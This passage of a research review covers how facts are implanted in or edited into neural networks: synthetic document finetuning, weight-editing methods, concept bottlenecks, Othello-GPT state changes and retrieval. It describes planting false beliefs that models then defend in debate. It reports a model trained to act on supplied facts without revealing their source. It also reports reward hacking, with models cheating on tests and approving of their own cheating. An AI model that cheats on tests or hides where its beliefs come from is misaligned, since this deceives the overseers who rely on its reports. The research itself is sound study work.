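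They compared three ways of implanting these facts in a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. The first was the best of 20 persuasive prompts. The second was AlphaEdit, with the description split into single-sentence edits. The third was synthetic document finetuning, in which another model writes news articles, textbook passages and papers that treat the fact as true, and Llama trains on them as it once trained on ordinary text. They used 40,000 such documents per fact, mixed with 40,000 web pages to keep Llama from bringing up the fact where it isn't relevant.

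The first test of how deeply a model believes a fact was whether it uses the fact in tasks only distantly related to it. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should write that temperature into the code for a smart oven and allow for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models given the prompt or the document training mostly did this. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a fact without the rest.

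They then challenged the models in three ways. They told a model that it had just been trained on something false and asked it to answer from common sense, asked it to find errors in a text that contained the implanted fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model, unless the fact was egregiously false. One such model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text.

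Longer reasoning, at least up to 1,200 tokens, made little difference to beliefs that had been trained into Qwen3-32B with documents. In Gao and colleagues' tests, facts edited into the same model with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit mostly disappeared once it began to reason.

The internal evidence is more mixed. An ordinary truth probe classified most facts from either prompting or document training as true, and the facts they replaced as false. But the prompted models gave up the new facts so easily that passing this probe can't be enough to establish firm belief. For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes to find any consistent difference between the false facts and genuine knowledge. The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed the document-trained ones about events after the training text ended and three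 of the five document-trained ones about earlier events. Detection doesn't prove disbelief, because the synthetic documents contain more words of surprise than ordinary web text, and the probes may have detected that difference instead.

This is the best evidence so far that a developer can give a network something close to a new belief. The comparison between methods is not fair, though, because AlphaEdit is designed for single triples, while document training used tens of thousands of texts for each fact. It does show that a belief may require much more than a one-line edit.

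Other researchers have been more cautious. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that training a model on documents doesn't remove the need to check whether it believes the fact, because it may be playing a role or hold the fact only in some contexts. In early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the method reliably implanted beliefs that appeared under direct questioning, but they often didn't appear in practical tasks.

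### What later training reveals

A belief should also affect how a model learns. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* with reward hacking, in which a model passes the tests for a programming task by cheating. Models that learn to cheat in training often start to misbehave in unrelated ways, apparently because they associate cheating with being bad. Telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case prevents the wider misbehavior. If documents could implant the same belief beforehand, they ought to have the same effect.

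Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even in debate, and approved of its own cheating. After it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model.

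Training on documents did work when it added an association the model didn't already have. Other documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, and a model trained on these and then taught to cheat reasoned that way more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that document training, at the scale they tried, can add a new association but not override an old one.

That would be a problem for corrections, since every correction replaces something. It also fits the experiment in which one mask restored many of the old answers after ROME and MEMIT edits. But the study used one model and one training task, and whether cheating is acceptable is a value judgment connected to much else in the training text, so the name of a football coach may be far easier to replace.

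Document training also requires a separate training run for every new set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe whatever fact appears in a marked field of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the field, and tested it on new facts. An answer counted as a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. However, when a user repeatedly objected, the model held these beliefs less firmly than models trained separately on each fact.

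Sutradhar and Roger also measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" registered in the network's middle layers as it answered. A false fact in the field produced a clear signal in the original model, but after training the signal was much like that for a true fact. They then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the field, and its scores rose further on most tests. Those scores are weaker evidence of belief because the model had been trained to pass such tests, and Sutradhar and Roger warn that it may only have learned not to mention its source.

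### Should an edited fact give way to evidence?

If an operator wrongly sets a broken valve to "healthy", Livingstone drops the entry when the next readings contradict it. Edited facts can also disappear, but for a worse reason. Later edits can erase them even when those edits concern other questions and provide no evidence against them. *The Mirage of Model Editing* used MEMIT to make 100 corrections to Llama 3 in five batches of 20 and retested the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch did well initially and then declined sharply. After 1,000 single edits, ROME and MEMIT had success rates of 0.2% or less, though later methods hold up much longer.

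Document training has the opposite problem. The models that kept their position in debate were defending falsehoods against correct arguments. Slocum and colleagues reasonably count this as success, because they wanted to know whether an implanted fact would persist. But if a developer had made a mistake, the same firmness would make it harder to correct. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should persist over time, although they suggest that some should stay stable within a conversation.

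An edited fact should surely be open to revision when new evidence arrives. Suppose a developer edits a model to name Luis Enrique as coach of Paris Saint-Germain, and the club later appoints someone else. The model should use the new name after reading the club's announcement, but it should not change its answer because a user insists that the coach is Thomas Tuchel. However, both the announcement and the user's claim reach the model as text, whereas Livingstone receives sensor readings and operators' messages separately. A ROME edit also leaves no record in the weights of who made it or on what grounds, so the model cannot compare them with the new evidence.

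Developers therefore have to decide whose corrections count. Hase and colleagues describe a conflict between two aims. People want a model to be fully corrigible, meaning it accepts any change its overseers make, however much the change contradicts its other beliefs. They also want it to resist false claims from users and retraining that would remove its safety training. Tests of editing methods don't distinguish these situations. Livingstone's designers gave the override messages to the ground team. It seems sensible to divide authority similarly here, by letting the developer set a fact and letting users offer evidence against it but not overrule it.

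*Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) describes a program that uses a rule of this kind and keeps a model's beliefs in a separate store. Each belief has a confidence between 0 and 1 and a label for its source. The program accepts a user's correction to a stored belief if the belief's confidence is below 0.75 or if a collection of documents supports the correction, and otherwise keeps the belief. It logs every decision. With a very small model and 60 facts, it accepted 44% of true corrections to beliefs it held and 15% of false ones.

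The rule depends on accurate confidence values. The values Cochinescu computed from the probabilities of the answer's tokens were worse than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Agreement among repeated answers worked better, though not well. A user can also overwrite any weakly held belief without evidence. The program stores an accepted correction with a confidence of 0.85, which is above the threshold, so once it has accepted a false correction, it will accept a later true one only if the documents support the true one. A person could at least use the log to find out when the false value was stored.

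## Networks with a state that a person can set

A language model has no variable for a fact, so editing methods have to change its weights. Some networks do have something like one, either because engineers built named variables into them or because researchers found states in the trained network that they can read and change. Developers can also leave the network unchanged and keep the facts in a store that it reads. In each case, a person sets the state directly, and the network computes its answer from it.

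### Concept bottleneck models

A radiologist who grades arthritis from a knee X-ray looks for certain signs, such as bone spurs or a narrow gap in the joint. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built networks that have to work through such a list. The first part, g, looks at the image x and gives each sign, or concept, a value. The second part, f, receives only those values and predicts the grade:

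ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

If the radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she changes that one value and f runs again.

Koh and colleagues tested this on knee X-rays with ten concepts, and on bird photographs in which 112 concepts, such as wing colour, help to identify one of 200 species. No radiologists took part; a program replaced the predicted values with the dataset's labels. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. On the bird photographs, accuracy rose little until the program had corrected several groups of concepts, partly because it picked the groups at random. The bird results are optimistic because the test assumed that the person never makes a mistake and that all birds of one species look alike.

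The bottleneck causes little loss of accuracy. On X-rays, these networks did at least as well as an ordinary one. On birds, the best of them misidentified the species 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

This is very close to an operator's override, because the concept has a name and a readable value, and the network recomputes the final answer from the new value. But the correction applies to only one image. For the next X-ray, g computes new values and may well make the same mistake, although some researchers store past corrections and reapply them to similar images. A correction also changes only the grade computed from the concept, and leaves the other concepts as they were.

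### When a correction makes the answer worse

Replacing a wrong value with the right one doesn't always help. Koh and colleagues trained one network to prioritize the grade far more than the concepts. When they replaced its concept values with the true ones, its error went up slightly.

The usual explanation is leakage, which means that a concept's value carries information that doesn't belong to the concept. Suppose g gives "bone spur" a value of 0.9 in mild cases and 0.7 in severe ones. A person would read both as "yes", but f can learn to tell them apart. A radiologist who sets the value to 1 confirms the bone spur and wipes out the hidden message about severity. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives two forms of leakage:

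I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y) and I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

Here I is mutual information, the amount of information one quantity contains about another. In the first form, the network's version of concept i contains more information about the final answer Y than the true concept i does. In the second, it contains more information about another concept j than the true concept i does.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) explains that training the two parts separately and rounding every concept to 0 or 1 before f receives it prevents leakage. This works badly when the list of concepts is incomplete. For example, a network will struggle to recognize reptiles if the list omits "scales", unless the information gets through some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real lists are nearly always incomplete, so an accurate network needs some leakage. On this view, leakage is harmless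 if training also rewards the network for answering correctly once a person has corrected every concept.

But hardly anyone will correct every concept. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a person corrects only some. The networks it studies have a side channel, a set of unnamed values that also pass from g to f.

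Suppose, to take an extreme and invented case, that the side channel records whether the network has misjudged the bone spur in an image. Then f can learn to reverse the bone-spur value whenever the side channel indicates a mistake, and it will always be right. If a radiologist then corrects the value, the side channel still indicates a mistake, so f reverses the corrected value and turns a right answer into a wrong one. Verghese and colleagues prove that this general kind of harm can be arbitrarily large even when a network comes arbitrarily close to meeting the conditions that were supposed to make leakage harmless.

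In practice, the harm from corrections was common but small. Networks were trained on bird photographs with 50 concepts at a time, and the concepts were corrected in 512 random orders. With the training that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends, the networks did better on average with all 50 concepts corrected than with none. Yet in 91.2% of the orders, the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for every correction that raises the error reduced this share to 51.4% and made the worst increases about 93% smaller.

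An operator who corrects a misread valve in Livingstone may also have to correct the sensor's entry, but can find that entry by name. The radiologist can't find what else to correct in a side channel, because its entries have no names.

### Passing a correction on to other concepts

If a user tells a bottleneck model that a bird is mainly yellow, the model's estimated probability that the bird has a yellow crown should rise, but in the original design it stays the same. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) changed this by having the network predict how the concepts vary together.

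Each concept gets a score η, which the formula 1/(1 + e^−η) turns into a probability. The network predicts an average μ for every score and a table Σ of how the scores vary with one another. When a user sets some of the concepts, the averages of the others become

μ_others + Σ_others,set · Σ_set,set⁻¹ · (η_set − μ_set)

The last factor is how far the user's correction moved the scores. The rest of the formula converts that distance into a shift for each of the other concepts.

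In an example with invented numbers, "yellow crown" has a score of −0.5, or a probability of 38%. Its score has a covariance of 0.8 with the score for "mainly yellow", and both scores have a variance of 1. When the user's correction moves "mainly yellow" from −1 to 1, the score for "yellow crown" becomes −0.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.1, or a probability of 75%.

In tests on birds, everyday objects and artificial data, accuracy rose faster with each correction than in networks that treat the concepts separately. The advantage was clearest for the first few corrections, which matter most because people don't want to check a hundred concepts. The concepts pass to f as zeros and ones, which limits leakage. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) mentions an alternative in which a separate network learns to update all the concepts after a person changes one.

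This is propagation through learned correlations instead of an engineer's constraints. In Livingstone's model, a closed valve never has flow. The table Σ records only that yellow birds tend to have yellow crowns, so if a user corrects a bird's colour to yellow and its crown is black, the network's prediction for the crown will wrongly shift towards yellow. The network also fixes the user's entry at 0 or 1, and nothing in the image can overturn it, although Vandenhirtz and colleagues acknowledge that users are sometimes wrong.

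### The board inside Othello-GPT

A concept bottleneck needs people to choose and label the concepts before training. Koh and colleagues doubted that anyone could set concepts in an ordinary network, because a probe might read a concept from the activations, but it was unclear how to change that concept alone. Two years later, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) made this kind of change in a small network trained on the board game Othello, which they described in *Emergent World Representations*.

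In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games. Each game was a list of squares in the order of play, with no rules or picture of the board. After training, the network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time.

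A probe could read the state of each square from the activations with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% in an untrained network. This shows that the activations contain the board, but not that the network uses it. So the researchers changed the board and checked whether the moves changed too:

1. They ran the network on an unfinished game and stopped at a middle layer.
2. They shifted the activations at the latest move, a little at a time, until the probe read one chosen square differently, for example as black instead of white.
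3. They ran the next layer, made the same shift in its output, and continued like this to the last layer.
4. They compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

The third step is necessary because later layers also use the earlier moves, which still imply the old board. In one example, the layer after the first change restored the disc's old colour, and the new colour stayed only after further changes.

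Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found an easier way. The network represents a disc as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it is, instead of as black or white. With that encoding, adding one fixed vector at each layer is enough to flip a disc or remove it. The table gives the average number of errors per board, counting both illegal moves among the network's top choices and legal moves missing from them:

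| Study and change | Activations unchanged | Activations changed |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, boards that can occur in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, boards that cannot occur in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The second row is the most impressive because no legal game leads to those boards, so the network can't have memorized their legal moves. It must have derived them from the altered state, as Livingstone derives the consequences of a new mode. Networks edited with ROME mostly fail to derive the consequences of an edit.

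Later work supports the basic finding. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and concluded that they learn the layout of the board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two games with different rules and found that the vectors for one game's board could change the other's almost as well as that game's own vectors.

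A high probe score can be weak evidence that a network tracks the board, because much of the board can be guessed from the list of moves. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measures how much, using a baseline that records who placed each disc but leaves out all the flips. This baseline gets 80% of the squares right. A simple probe for black and white gets only 74%, so its score is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. The probe for "mine" and "yours" gets 99% and closes 92% of the gap between a baseline of this kind and a perfect score, so that part of the claim is well supported.

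The network also doesn't always need its representation of the board to find legal moves. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suspect that the network has simpler shortcuts for nearly full boards. Changing the represented board still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors on average, so the shortcuts don't replace it entirely. But having two ways to compute an answer makes a network harder to correct, because changing one may not affect the other.

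*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that networks trained further to output the whole board often recover only enough of it to determine the legal moves. Different boards can have the same legal moves, and the original training did not teach the network to tell such boards apart. The state may therefore be reliable for choosing a move but less reliable for other purposes.

The procedure is rather forceful compared with setting a variable in Livingstone. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the activations to scratch paper that many layers write on and read from, so controlling the state may require changes at several layers. Chawla and colleagues caution that changing all eight layers at once may be a stronger intervention than necessary. The change also applies to only one prediction, and it leaves the list of moves as it was, still implying the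 old board.

### Swapping the middle of a two-step answer

A language model can have intermediate states that matter in the same way as the state of the 64-square board. To name the capital of the US state that contains Dallas, a model can go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced these steps in one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

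The researchers first trained a more readable network to imitate the model's MLP layers. This network is built from "features", patterns of activation that often correspond to one recognizable thing. For the Dallas question, a group of features for Texas was active between the question and the answer. They then suppressed those features and switched on the ones for California, which they had recorded from a similar question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". When they used the features for Georgia instead, it answered "Atlanta".

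This is the kind of propagation that He and colleagues often found missing after ROME edits. Here the researchers changed the intermediate state itself, so the second step started from the new state and found its capital.

The swap from Texas to California lasts for one run of the network and changes no stored fact, so the model places Dallas in Texas again the next time somebody asks. The swap also depends on stored facts, since "Sacramento" comes from what the model has learned about California. To make the correction last, a developer would have to repeat the swap whenever it was needed and have some way of knowing when that was, because applying it in every conversation would cause errors in the model's answers about Houston.

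The researchers found a shortcut here too, a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the one through Texas. They also reported that their tracing method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can reason from a state that somebody else has set, but it falls far short of giving an operator a list of such states to look through.

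### Facts kept outside the network

If a fact is stored outside the network, nobody needs to find it inside. Pinter and Elhadad (2023), in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, recommend looking facts up in external sources instead of editing weights. They argue that direct editing is not a trustworthy systematic remedy for factual errors, although it has helped researchers understand how networks work. They also think it does some harm because it encourages people to believe that a language model can be a reliable source of facts. One alternative they prefer is retrieval, which separates the memory for facts from the ability to reason and write.

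In a retrieval system, a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. To correct the name of a football coach, a person edits a document. The correction then applies to every later question for which the search finds that document. Anyone with access can read or undo it, and the model's weights stay the same. Editing the document achieves most of what an operator's message to Livingstone does.

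The main objection is that the old fact is still in the network, where it can conflict with the new one. The network often uses the new fact anyway, and in Cohen and colleagues' tests, putting a fact in the prompt led to far more correct conclusions than editing it into the weights. But the models that Slocum and colleagues had given false facts in a prompt often dropped them when challenged. That is reasonable for a false fact, but a model might also drop a true correction that contradicts its training.

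A supplied fact can also change answers that it should not affect. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study corrections made by placing examples before the question. Some examples state the new fact, such as the name of the newest iPhone. Others rephrase the question, and a third kind repeats neighbouring facts that should stay the same, such as the name of the newest iPad. A small trained program chooses the examples one by one and decides when to stop.

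An earlier program of this kind was rewarded only when the model gave the new fact, and it learned to leave out the examples that protected neighbouring facts. Wang and colleagues added penalties for changing neighbouring facts and for failing on reworded questions. A Llama model with three billion weights then gave the new fact in 91.1% of cases, up from 87.1%, and kept 63.4% of its neighbouring answers, up from 41.0%. Success on reworded questions fell slightly, to 77.7%. Keeping a correction out of the weights therefore doesn't by itself prevent side effects, since more than a third of the neighbouring answers still changed. However, the model is small, and the method is built to override what the model has stored, whereas ordinary retrieval only adds to it.

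A more thorough solution is to keep the network from storing the facts. "Limited memory" language models, which researchers at Cornell University and elsewhere described in 2025, learn during training to query a database when they need a fact. Training excludes the database's replies from the text the network must predict, so the network gets practice looking facts up and much less practice memorizing them. A person can then change or delete an entry, and little in the weights should contradict the change. The published models were small. The approach also requires training a new model from the start, so it can't correct an existing one.

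Cochinescu's program handles the conflict by checking its sources in a fixed order. It searches its own store of beliefs first and queries the language model only if the store has no answer. After that it tries a document collection, and finally a one-step deduction from a table of rules. An accepted correction therefore always takes precedence over the weights. The program can also say that it was wrong, but only if its log contains a matching change, so it can't apologize for a mistake it hasn't corrected.

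The program's weakness is that it accepts every correction about something that isn't in the store yet. With these included, it accepted 87.5% of true corrections and 42% of false ones, so the store's accuracy depends on who is allowed to write to it.

An external store doesn't work out consequences either. Suppose one entry names the coach of Paris Saint-Germain and another gives Thomas Tuchel's current employer. Someone who corrects the first may forget the second, and the two entries will then contradict each other. This is a ripple failure, even though no neural network is involved. A person can at least find both entries. For the second to follow from the first, somebody has to write down how they depend on each other, as NASA's engineers did for valves and switches. EchoEdit tries to do this automatically.

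### Correcting an assistant that people are using

As far as is publicly known, the companies behind the large commercial assistants don't use ROME or MEMIT to correct them as of 2026. Instead, they periodically release a model trained on newer text, which corrects many outdated facts at once but can't target a particular one. Between releases, the assistant can search the web, which works if it searches and finds a good page.

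The developer can also put a fact into the system prompt, the standing instructions that an assistant receives before every conversation. Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts, and several from 2025 included the winner of the American presidential election of November 2024 because the models' knowledge of it was unreliable. This comes close to a belief override, since it is one readable sentence that applies to every conversation and that the company can delete when it is no longer needed. It doesn't scale well, though, because nobody could list every outdated fact at the start of each conversation.

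In 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory, which is a list of short notes about the user, such as where they live. The user can read and delete these notes. The company later let the assistant draw on past conversations as well, but not everything it takes from them appears in the list.

System prompts also contain a lot of policy. The prompts that gave Claude facts about the election also included an instruction not to open its answers by praising the question. Pell and colleagues' design has separate messages for what is true and for what the system may do, but an assistant receives both as sentences in one text, so they are easy to confuse. A model given the order "Say that the coach is Luis Enrique" instead of the correction "The coach is Luis Enrique" could follow it while still reasoning as if Tuchel had the job. Gao and colleagues saw something similar when a model treated a supplied fact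 as a claim it had to go along with.

Companies sometimes use a policy override when a person has asked for a correction. In 2023 an Australian mayor threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely described him as guilty in a bribery case that he had helped to expose. In late 2024, Ars Technica reported, ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write his name. The block kept ChatGPT from repeating the false story about him, but also from telling the true one. It did not apply to developers who used OpenAI's models directly, so the models could still output whatever their weights held about him.
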